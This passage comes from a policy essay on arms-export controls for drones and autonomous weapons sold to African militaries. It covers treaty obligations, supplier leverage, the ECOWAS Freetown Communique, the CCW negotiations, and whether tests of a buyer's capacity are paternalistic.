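This test works better for deliberate abuse than for poor staff work. An army that bombs worshippers by mistake may not have committed a serious violation, so an exporter could foresee more such mistakes and still approve the sale. ICRC guidance partly addresses this by suggesting that exporters also assess whether the buyer has the capacity to use the weapon lawfully.

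Several of the governments that supply Africa's wars are not bound by the treaty anyway.

| Seller | Arms Trade Treaty | Known requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Signed in 2013, not ratified | An export licence and an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the arms |
| China | Party since 2020 | Sales should serve the buyer's self-defence, not harm regional stability and not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs |
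| United States | Signed in 2013, announced in 2019 that it would not ratify | Review by Congress, end-use monitoring and sometimes training |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed in 2013, not ratified | Little is public |
| Iran | Never signed | Little is public |

No evidence has emerged that Turkey or China requires African buyers to have image analysts or a method for estimating civilian harm, though their contracts are secret and may include such requirements. But China's principle of non-interference makes it awkward for it to question how a government picks its targets in a civil war. At the UN in September, China's delegate criticised the "irresponsible transfer" of conventional weapons, according to a UN transcript. Chinese CH-4 drones had by then reached the RSF in Sudan. According to the UN transcript of the expert group's session, Turkey said that the group's work should not become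 the basis for a legally binding instrument and that nothing in the report should affect legitimate industrial activities.

A seller keeps some influence after delivery because the buyer will need more bombs. Turkey, for example, could withhold its next shipment of MAM-Ls until Nigeria published the outcome of the Tudun Biri court-martial. A party to the Arms Trade Treaty can reassess the risk before granting each new export licence for munitions, based on how the buyer used the last batch.

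Export conditions can do little while a buyer can turn to another supplier. Canada used this kind of influence on Turkey itself. Early TB2 drones carried a Canadian camera, and in April 2021 Canada cancelled the export permits after concluding that Azerbaijan had used the cameras in Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to Turkey's assurances. Turkish industry replaced the camera with one of its own, and the drone continued to sell. Buyers had earlier turned to China and Turkey because the United States was reluctant to export armed drones. In 2016 the United States and more than 40 other governments signed a non-binding joint declaration that exporters of armed drones should consider a buyer's record of keeping its international obligations, but China did not join.

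### What African governments have asked for

African states have mostly asked for binding rules on the weapons. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of the African Union, drew attention to the need for meaningful human control in its Resolution 473 of 2021. That year, the African Group at the UN talks called for a new legally binding instrument with both bans and regulations.

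The fullest regional statement is ECOWAS's *Freetown Communique* (2024), which representatives of the West African bloc's members issued at a conference in Sierra Leone that April. They feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and would spread to criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups. They blamed inadequate international regulation of the arms trade for making the region's conflicts worse, and committed to supporting urgent negotiations. According to the advocacy group Article 36, Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, opened the conference by stressing that ECOWAS states needed to lead on the issue and could do so.

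The communiqué does not mention targeting staff or the remotely piloted drones that several West African armies were already flying. It also does not list the governments that took part. Mali and Burkina Faso, two of the region's main drone users, had announced three months earlier that they were leaving ECOWAS, so the communiqué is weak evidence of their views.

Support then grew quickly in Geneva. Lesotho, Malawi and Sierra Leone were among the states behind Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). Angola, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, which counted 46 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number had passed 70 by the end of the March session, partly because a group of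 African states had signed up. In September 2026 Algeria called for negotiations on behalf of all the African parties to the convention.

South Africa also wanted a clear negotiating mandate, but warned that moving the issue to another forum could deepen divisions. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a way to stay inside the convention without needing consensus. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the 128 parties (65) agree, a conference must meet to negotiate it. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 in favour of negotiations, so the African parties may be able to decide whether this route works.

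Nigeria's support for negotiations may be sincere, but it currently costs little, since the rules under discussion would not cover its remotely piloted drones.

### Whether capacity tests are paternalistic

A rule that only militaries with enough trained staff may buy certain weapons would exclude many African armies and few NATO ones. Critics can reasonably call this paternalistic, because the states with the largest staffs would keep the weapons and decide who else was fit to have them. Those states would still meet their own standard after a failure like the school strike at Minab. A government fighting an insurgency may also ask why foreign officials should choose its weapons.

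Participants in the talks raised versions of this worry. The Freetown communiqué warned that, without equitable development, new technologies could reinforce existing inequalities. Maat for Peace wanted technology transferred to developing countries so that nobody could monopolise it. India's delegate said states live with "different security realities" and opposed stigmatising new technology.

One reply is that African governments have themselves asked for restrictions, while powerful states have resisted them. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the September report. This is a good defence of limits that bind every state, but not of a test of the buyer's staff, which the Freetown communiqué never requested.

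Another reply is that the people at risk are the importing state's own citizens, who may disagree with their government. Villagers in Tudun Biri were still waiting for a verdict more than two years after the strike. A supplier that refuses to sell Nigeria more bombs until there is a verdict is deciding what it will take part in, which is different from governing Nigeria. But suppliers refuse selectively, and often for reasons of trade or alliance.

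A fairer test would assess each strike, regardless of the army's size. Before any attack, the person approving it would have to record who identified the target, how they identified it, and when someone last checked it. The planners at Minab would have struggled to justify their strike this way because their information was about ten years old. A battalion with a scout who knows the area might meet the requirement easily.

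Limits that apply to every army can still restrict some more than others. A ban on target profiles for ordinary pick-ups would barely restrict a force preparing to fight tanks, but would greatly restrict one whose enemies drive pick-ups. This is a reason to pair the limits with help, as states already do for mines. Some of this help would be cheap and would not require anyone to assess the buyer. For example, a manufacturer could supply each bomb with a table giving its warhead's danger radius, which a crew can read in the ground station.
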